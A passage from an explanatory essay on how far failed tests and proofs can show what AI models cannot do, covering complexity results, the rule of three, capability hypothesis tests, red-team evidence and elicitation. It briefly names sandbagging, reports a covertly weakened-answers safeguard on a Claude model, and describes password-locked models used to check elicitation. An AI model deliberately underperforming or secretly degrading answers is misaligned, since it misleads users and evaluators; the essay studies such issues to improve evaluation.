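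This proof also has a limited scope, because it covers only circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these may be much weaker than the AND, OR and NOT circuits of ordinary computing. The result doesn't imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, and the results proved about those are still very weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes an OpenAI model's proof in November that the size of a circuit for checking whether every item in a list is different must grow slightly faster than the length of the list. Earlier results for problems of this kind had shown only that it must grow in proportion.

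The most famous assumption of this type, P ≠ NP, is also unproved. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he believes the classes differ. He expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", which is itself a negative claim about AI. His reason is that a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails.

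A reader of the blog objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would need to be just as sure that people couldn't settle the question in hundreds of years. The reader also mentioned the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it once looked hopeless because a proof had to rule out any denser arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

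The objection is a good one. Fortnow may well be right that current techniques don't reach P versus NP, but that is a reason to say "not yet". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a similar expectation that failed. He had never expected that proving large matrices take more than about n² steps to multiply would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In November an OpenAI model proved the matrix result and showed that the true exponent is 9/4.

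### Trusted assumptions that turned out to be false

Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and that P ≠ NP. Many also believed two other hypotheses about hard problems until an AI system refuted both in October 2026.

The first hypothesis concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The second concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n places. Researchers had sped up both methods by small factors, but under the hypotheses no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered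 the central algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted an explanation of why people believed these hypotheses, which he published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after they were refuted. Many people had tried to find a faster method, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. People had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for one well-chosen problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He knew of nothing like that for 3SUM or shortest paths, though for each of them, 15 to 20 other problems would have faster algorithms if and only if it did. He described his remaining reason as "just my opinion".

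Mathematicians had also proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps for any method that only checks the signs of simple sums of three inputs, and similar results for methods that find shortest paths by comparing paths. Those theorems are still true, but they don't apply to the new algorithms, which replace the numbers with an unweighted network and use matrix multiplication to count its triangles.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. So even leading experts, searching in roughly the right place, had missed the answer.

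The improvement has almost no practical use. If one ignores constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. The work would be halved only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The improvement disproves the claim that no algorithm beats n² by a fixed power, but not the claim that nobody has a much faster program for the lists people actually have.

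In an even more extreme case later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), Anthropic's in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. But impractical first versions can improve, and within a month there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

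When a hypothesis is disproved, claims that depended on it lose that support but may still be true. Fortnow made this point in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), adding that the new method does not help with problems such as finding the travelling salesman's shortest tour. These cases do not show that experts' assumptions are usually wrong. Gasarch noted that a fourth assumption experts favoured, the unique games conjecture, had turned out to be true. Experts have also been too optimistic. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent for matrix multiplication was 2, which would have required a faster method than the one now proved to be the best possible.

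### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing required grows too fast to be feasible as the problem gets larger.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program below a certain size that responds to situations as a person might. The program only has to beat random guessing by a modest margin, and she only has to find one some of the time. According to the argument, if even this idealised task is intractable,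 the real one must be at least as hard.

Their proof works by reduction, showing that a method for one problem would also solve another, in this case Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone supplies examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, and promises that either some small, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a working method, she could run it on these examples and see whether it produced a program that beat chance. But assuming that NP problems have no efficient solution, Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable, so her method can't exist.

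Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the reduction runs it on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. To make the proof work, van Rooij and colleagues had to require a method that can learn from any source of examples a computer can generate efficiently. Nobody has such a method, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples. Human behaviour is far more orderly than arbitrary examples. People's recorded chess moves, for instance, almost always obey the rules of chess.

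Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, replacing "human-like intelligence" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, would prove that task impossible too. Neural networks have been able to do that task since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is varied enough to count as almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that this would be a very interesting result, but nobody has proved it. Another would be to use the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose outputs are practically impossible to predict without knowing the algorithm. But people need pen and paper for most of these, and learning them is much easier for a learner that sees the intermediate steps or finds the program in its data. A repaired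 proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for learning methods suited to the data, as the networks that first mastered ImageNet were.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as published, though it doesn't show that machines can learn human-like intelligence. Guerzhoy accepts van Rooij and colleagues' point that nobody has proved such AI inevitable. The proof's very low standard of success also counts against it, because language models already predict human writing much better than chance. A defender could answer that writing is only part of human behaviour and that the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows, but then the conclusion applies much less clearly to the AI that companies are building.

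### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Anyone who relies on an argument like this should allow for the chance that it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula. Let X be the event that an argument is supposed to exclude, and A the statement that the argument is sound:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

The vertical bar means "given that". An expert's calculation supplies only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound.

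Suppose a developer argues that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to cause some disaster. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the model has a 10% chance of being able to cause the disaster. The first part of the formula, for a sound argument, is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million. The second, for a flawed argument, is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The total is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

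A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The possibility of a flaw matters most when the claimed probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a particle collider creating a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that on its own. Even an argument that X is impossible, which makes P(X | A) zero, can leave P(X) well above zero because the argument may be flawed.

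The objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it holds for moderate probabilities, but one in a million leaves almost no room below. Ord and colleagues say that independent arguments help, in answer to another objection, that nobody could ever rule anything out because any argument might be flawed. If a second argument also gives one in a million and has its own 1% chance of a flaw, both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the total in the example falls to about one in 90,000. However, two proofs that share an assumption are not independent.

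The formula is also easy to abuse, because a critic can choose any figure for P(X | not A). That figure should be the probability one would assign to X without the argument. It is tiny for perpetual motion, because the experimental evidence for conservation of energy would still stand if one derivation were mistaken. It may be large for an AI capability that well-funded companies are pursuing.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into those in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a proof, nearly eliminate mistakes in the calculations. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, as Szeider did for OpenAI's refutation, and that it describes the real system. The main problem with van Rooij and colleagues' proof was in the model, and no proof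 checker would have found it.

Suppose someone thought before reading the paper that machines had a 50% chance of learning human-like intelligence. If they were 90% sure that the proof was sound and described real human data, their estimate should fall to 5%. If Guerzhoy's objection then lowered that confidence from 90% to 5%, their estimate should return to about 48%.

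## How many failed attempts are enough?

For most of the capabilities people argue about, no theorem applies, so the evidence has to come from tests. Suppose the historian gives the model 20 pages of the parish register and it transcribes none of them correctly. Its success rate could still be above zero, since a model that gets one page in twenty right would fail all 20 about 36% of the time. But we can easily calculate an upper limit on the rate from the 20 failures.

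### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model succeeds on one try, and assume for now that every try is independent and has the same *p*. The probability that the model fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

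**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

When *n* is large, this is almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published the shortcut in a medical journal in 1983 as the "rule of three".

| Failures, with no successes | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
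| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) used the rule to warn their fellow surgeons. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death. Eypasch and colleagues collected published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such study.

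The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run of failures this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, a tester also needs a starting probability for the rate, as Bayes' rule requires.

The starting point can make a large difference. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. An old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. But suppose a doctor had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and had been 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%. After those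 167 patients, the doctor could be 95% sure it was below 0.11%.

That reasoning works because the old agent's results predict the new one's well. But a new AI model is usually more capable than its predecessor, so a starting estimate based on the predecessor's record is probably too low.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a limit that seems cautious can understate a risk. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three to estimate the rate of false alarms, her chance of having the disease came out below 2%, while their best estimate was about 5%. Similarly, assuming that an AI model is as capable as an upper limit allows is cautious when the capability is dangerous, but reckless when somebody is relying on the model to spot tumours.

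### Why a 1% success rate matters

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries will probably fail both times if someone tries it twice, but in 100 independent tries it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For *k* independent tries, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the success rate per try. Researchers call its average over a set of problems "pass@k". Models fail many hard tasks in mathematics and software on the first try, but *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated attempts can raise the success rate to nearly 100%. A proof checker can then find the one correct proof among a hundred, but there is no similar way to pick the correct forecast out of a hundred.

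Much smaller rates matter when many people use a model. If it does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a million uses will produce about ten cases. Getting the upper limit down to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tries without a success. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in public use handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

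Jones and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a tester can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand answer from a one-in-a-billion answer without waiting for either to appear. They measured these probabilities for undesirable answers and found that the highest ones rose in a regular pattern as they added prompts. When they extended the pattern from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so it is sensitive to which prompts the tester included. It is also hard to apply to tasks that take hours, because no single continuation counts as success.

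The same average success rate can come from very different patterns of success across problems. Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers right across a large set of problems. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, it will solve about 63% of them with 100 tries at each, and nearly all with 1,000. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, more tries won't solve any others. Most real sets are probably somewhere in between. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when a set contains enough very hard problems, the unsolved share falls only as a power of the number of tries. If that power is one half, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many tries.

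A tester should report how the failures were distributed across problems. A hundred failures at one problem limit the likely success rate on that problem, while one failure at each of a hundred different problems limits only the average rate. In the second case, the model might still solve nearly 3% of such problems every time.

### Testing a rate against a threshold

No number of failures can show that a model's success rate is exactly zero, so a testable negative claim has to give an upper limit on the rate, such as "this model succeeds less than 1% of the time". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat such claims as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a safety threshold, presumes that the model's success rate is at or above it, and drops that presumption only if a model at the threshold would rarely succeed so few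 times. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent.

With a threshold of 1%, 299 failures and no successes are enough at the usual 5% error level. But a single success would prevent the test from ruling out the capability, even if the model's true rate were well below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, the model has a 74% chance of getting through 299 tries without a success. This chance of reaching the right conclusion is called the test's power. A test that allows one success needs 473 tries to keep the same error level, but its power is 92%.

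A test can also be too small to support a negative claim even if every attempt fails. A model with a 1% success rate has a 61% chance of failing 50 tries in a row, so 50 failures are weak evidence that its rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This doesn't show that any of the models had the capability.

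Testers want to look at results as they come in, but doing so can invalidate an ordinary test. Suppose a tester plans 299 tries with no successes allowed, sees one success, and decides to continue to 473 tries, where one success is allowed. Either test alone would wrongly clear a model with a 1% success rate about 5% of the time, but this combination does so 7.6% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who continually checks an ordinary test is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is nothing to find.

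The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, avoids this problem. The tester picks two rates, say 1% and 0.1%, and tracks how many times more probable the results so far are under the lower rate than under the higher one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. If the ratio reaches 20, the tester concludes that the rate is below 1%. If it falls to a second, lower limit, the tester gives up.

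Zhou and colleagues explain why such methods work by comparing the ratio to the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the rate is below 1%. If the rate is actually 1%, the bets are fair, so the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The tester may therefore stop at any time.

If every try fails, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 tries, 30% fewer than the 473 that the fixed test needs when it allows one success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

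They also give corrections for testing many capabilities at once. If a model has 20 capabilities exactly at the threshold, and each test wrongly clears one 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be wrongly cleared. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests, leaving 0.25% for each. With a threshold of 1%, each test then needs 597 failed attempts instead of 299. The Simes correction is less demanding when several tests give strong results.

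A developer that relaxes its safeguards separately for each capability should use a correction. If it relaxes them only when all 20 tests are clean, a capability at the threshold still has at most a 5% chance of being missed, so the ordinary standard is enough.

### What 520 clean results are worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output. One widely used set contains 520 prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them harmlessly, and its true rate of harmful answers is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of this clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 divided by 0.77, or about 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still put a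 44% probability on the higher one.

The same prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. The table shows how many clean results are needed to meet different standards.

| Standard | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of missing a rate this high | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
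| Tenfold evidence against this rate and for half of it | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold evidence against this rate and for half of it | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row suits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay.

A harm rate depends on both what a model can do and what it refuses to do. A model that refuses all 520 requests may still be able to fulfil them. Failures in a capability test are evidence about ability only if the test prevents refusals or counts them separately.

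Someone who asks whether a capability is absent usually wants to distinguish some success rate from zero, which is easier than distinguishing it from half that rate. The likelihood ratio for a 0.1% success rate against zero is 0.59 after 520 failures and less than 0.0001 after 10,000. Kaur writes that a clean result has a ratio of about 1 for whether a model is capable at all, however many tries there were. That is too strong unless "capable" includes models that succeed arbitrarily rarely. Enough independent failures are strong evidence against any specific nonzero success rate.

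A better procedure usually helps more than extra tries. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. If a single prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time on unsafe models and 0.05% of the time on acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to reach the same ratio. But a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is a poor test. Even five failures give a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign.

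The same reasoning applies to capabilities. A model without the capability may pass a test by guessing, by remembering the answer from its training data, or because the task was easier than the tester thought. A task that capable models nearly always pass and incapable ones nearly always fail therefore provides as much evidence as a great many tasks that even a capable model seldom passes.

To know how often a procedure succeeds when the capability is present, testers need a positive control, which is a model already known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. No control exists for a capability that no model has yet shown. In that case, testers can at least have a human expert attempt the task with the same instructions and tools to check whether it is possible as set.

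### When the tries are not independent

All these numbers are valid only if the tries are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails one prompt tends to fail others like it, so counting each prompt as a separate try can greatly overstate the evidence. Statisticians correct for this approximately by dividing the number of tries by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (identical results). With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. If ρ is 1, they count as about 21, and the limit is about 13%.

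According to Kaur, a campaign in which an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the model's last reply, counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

The upper limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users, and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. But the real questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble what someone determined to misuse a model would try.

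### From tested tasks to untested ones

Whether a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks depends on how the tasks are related (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, 2026).

Suppose the historian wants to know the model's success rate in each of 100 archives. If the archives have nothing in common, the historian has to test each one separately, which takes about 100 times as many tests as a single archive. If the same kinds of page occur in all of them, in different proportions, the historian can draw one mixed sample and give each page more weight when estimating the rate for archives where such pages are common. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the archives overlap, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of archives. With the same overlap, going from 10 archives to 1,000 would take less than twice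 as many tests.

Claims that allow few exceptions are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues proved this for hidden errors, and the proof also applies to hidden successes. One model might fail on every input, while another succeeds only on a single block of 1,001 inputs out of about a trillion. A tester who doesn't know where the block is could make 270 million queries and still have a 75% chance of missing it, in which case the two models would look identical. The second model can be simple, since it only has to check whether an input lies between two numbers.

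Wu and colleagues also describe an exception, in which a few tests are enough. A parity function takes a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so ten random tests would miss a wrong one only once in 1,024 cases.

Anyone who generalises from failed tests therefore needs a reason to think the capability, if present, would show up widely. There is a fairly good reason in the case of old handwriting, because a model that can read one page by a clerk can probably read most of that clerk's pages. The reason is weaker for security flaws in software, since finding each one may require a different idea.

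Human testers usually follow up whatever looks promising rather than choosing tasks at random, and Zhou and colleagues note that testers often examine only 10 to 50 cases. The statistical method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* allows for this by distinguishing two hypotheses. One is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sizeable group of inputs on which it performs below a target. The other is that this particular auditor's strategy will eventually find one. To test a negative claim about a capability, the auditor would look instead for a kind of task on which the model succeeds too often.

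Finding such a task refutes the negative claim, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiments about 20 cases were sometimes enough for a firm conclusion. If the auditor finds nothing, that is evidence that this strategy wouldn't find such a task, but it supports the negative claim only if the auditor was good enough to find any that exist. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from a weak auditor's failure.

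Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, similarly treat the most dangerous ability that any test has revealed as a lower bound on what a model can do. The gap between that bound and the model's actual level depends on how sensitive the tests are near that level. If a model passes ten easy tests and fails one extremely hard one, its actual level could be almost anywhere between them.

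### How much of the search space has anyone covered?

Astronomers face a similar problem in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). By 2018, they had listened for radio signals for nearly sixty years without finding any, and some people had concluded that there were probably few or none to find. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) calculated how much searching astronomers had done.

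A signal could come from any direction and distance, and vary in strength, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and how often it repeats. Wright and colleagues combined these into an eight-dimensional search space and estimated that the main radio searches had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. If the whole space were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly a large hot tub.

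Wright and colleagues also specify what a failed search excludes. One project observed 692 stars and found nothing. This rules out continuous, narrow-band transmitters near those stars, within a certain range of frequencies and above a certain power, whose signals were reaching Earth at the time. It doesn't rule out a network of one-megawatt transmitters spread through space about a light year apart. To measure what a search would catch, they recommend adding artificial signals to the data and checking whether the software finds them, which is a form of positive control.

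Even a very weak limit can be useful. A reviewer once compared an early neutrino experiment to standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon, and concluding that it is more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that the first people to try this did learn something about the moon.

The fraction of the search space covered depends heavily on how one defines the space. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites an earlier estimate, by Jill Tarter and colleagues, of between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The lower figure assumes that a transmitter lasts 100 years, and the higher figure assumes 3 billion years. If the search space were the Earth's oceans, these fractions would equal less than a tenth of a millilitre and 2,100 litres of seawater, respectively.

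*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) raises the more serious objection that the calculation takes no account of where signals are likely to be. Much of the unsearched space may have almost no chance of containing one. A search that covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities can still have a high probability of detection if it covers the likely ones, or if what it is looking for is common wherever it exists. A glass of seawater is a poor test for fish but a good test for bacteria, which are in practically every glass.

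Tests for an AI capability can vary in many ways, including the wording of the prompt, the examples in it, the tools available, the number of tries, the computing time and any further training. If each of these six has ten options, there are a million combinations, and a tester who tries 1,000 of them has covered 0.1%. However, most of the combinations differ in ways that hardly matter, and experience with earlier models gives testers some idea of which differences are important.

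## When does a failed test show that a model cannot do the task?

Repeating a test can put an upper limit on a model's success rate under that test's conditions, but it can't show whether those conditions are causing the failures. Suppose the historian's chatbot app shrinks every photograph to a thumbnail before the model receives it. The model could fail on 1,000 pages in a row, and the rule of three would put its success rate below 0.3%, but only for photographs that small.

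A model's performance is what it did in a test, while its ability is what it could do under all the conditions that a claim covers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is only about the testing set-up if it doesn't say how the testers drew out the ability. A tester has to rule out the other explanations for a failure before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

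### How a capable model can fail

| Cause | Example | How a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt | The software cuts off the end of the instructions | Read exactly what the model received |
| Broken tools | A website that the task requires no longer exists | Read the record of the run |
| Refusal | The model declines a question about viruses | Count refusals separately, or test a version trained not to refuse |
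| Small inference budget | The run stops halfway through the work | Raise the limit |
| Too few tries | The model succeeds once in 20 attempts but gets only three | Repeat the task |
| Faulty scoring | The scoring program expects "0.5" and rejects "1/2" | Have people mark a sample of the answers |
| Degraded copy | A hosting company runs a compressed version of the model | Compare the results with the developer's published scores |

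A model may also underperform deliberately, which testers call sandbagging, and these checks may not reveal it.

A score alone seldom shows why a model failed, so careful testers read the transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a 0 to 3 scale for whether broken tools affected a run. A run scores 2 if a tool clearly failed but the model worked around it, and 3 if the model failed because a required tool was often or always unavailable. A failure that scores 3 is almost no evidence about the model's ability, so the tester should fix the tool and repeat the run.

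*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even well-built tests don't remove the need to read transcripts, because models solve complex tasks in ways that surprise their testers, so no one can prevent every problem in advance. Transcripts also reveal errors that make a model look too good. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) discovered only after finishing its tests that the official software for one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) had been showing models examples from the benchmark itself.

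### The filters on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Claude Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use. Filters screened each prompt before it reached the model and stopped those that seemed to be about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. People whose prompts were stopped got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how they accessed Fable 5.

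*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how this affected independent tests. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model scored 93% and ranked second if Opus 4.8's replacement answers counted, but scored 56% and ranked 94th if every refusal counted as a failure.

Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do alone. The difference of about 38 percentage points comes from questions that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the filters must have blocked at least 38% of the test. Fable 5 therefore received at most 62% of the questions, and its score of 56% means it answered at least 89% of those correctly. Someone who saw only the lower score could have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at science.

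One safeguard was much harder for testers to notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model's 319-page safety document disclosed a safeguard against its use for advanced AI development. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but its answers would be deliberately weakened without the user being told. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. While it was hidden, someone testing the model's skill at AI research could have read every transcript and still mistaken a weakened answer for the best the model could do.

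Testing without the filters measures the model's ability better, but the public can't use that version. The filters should be on when testing whether Fable 5 can help with biology homework, and off when testing a claim that the underlying model lacks dangerous biological knowledge. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, tells testers to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

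### Elicitation, step by step

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance. A tester can ask the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and pick the best. A scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated rounds of work, often helps too, as does fine-tuning (a short period of further training). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as multiplying the computing used in training by five to twenty.

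Testers differ in the details, but a thorough procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Decide what ability the claim is about and whose use of the model matters. Choose a baseline for comparison and run a small pilot study.
2. Give the model a fair start, with clear instructions, working tools and a way to keep track of long tasks. If the model refuses, use a version trained not to.
3. Divide the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. NAAIMES suggests two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Without this separation, testers may perfect a prompt that works only on the tasks they have seen.
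4. Try different prompts, tools and settings on the tuning tasks, including how much reasoning the model does before it answers. After each round, read the failed runs and fix the most common causes of failure.
5. Run the final test, with several tries at each task.
6. Check the procedure itself. One way is to apply it to a model that somebody has trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether the testers find the skill without the password.
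7. Report which settings the testers tried and dropped, why each failed run failed, and whether anyone knows an easy way to raise the score.

Testers reading the failed runs need to separate spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a bug fix or a little training would prevent it on almost any task. If the historian's software crops the bottom line off each page, the resulting errors are spurious. If the model gets a clear image of the whole page but confuses the clerk's long "s" with an "f", the failure is real, because there is no obvious fix. Other failures involve trade-offs. For example, the model might check every letter so carefully that it runs out of budget before the end of the page. Telling it to hurry would help here but might cause mistakes on harder pages.

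Testers should correct spurious failures even during the final test, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures during tuning, but let any that appear in the final test stand. Correcting spurious failures suits a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would repair the fault too. It would be misleading in a report on how well an app works for historians, who would have to put up with faults such as cropped pages.

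Deciding whether a failure is real takes judgement, and the right answer can change over time. In 2024, testers could reasonably have counted it as a real failure if a model lost track of a task too long for its context window. Standard testing software can now have the model summarise its earlier work and continue, so the same failure may mean only that the testers left that feature off.

### What happened when testers raised the budget

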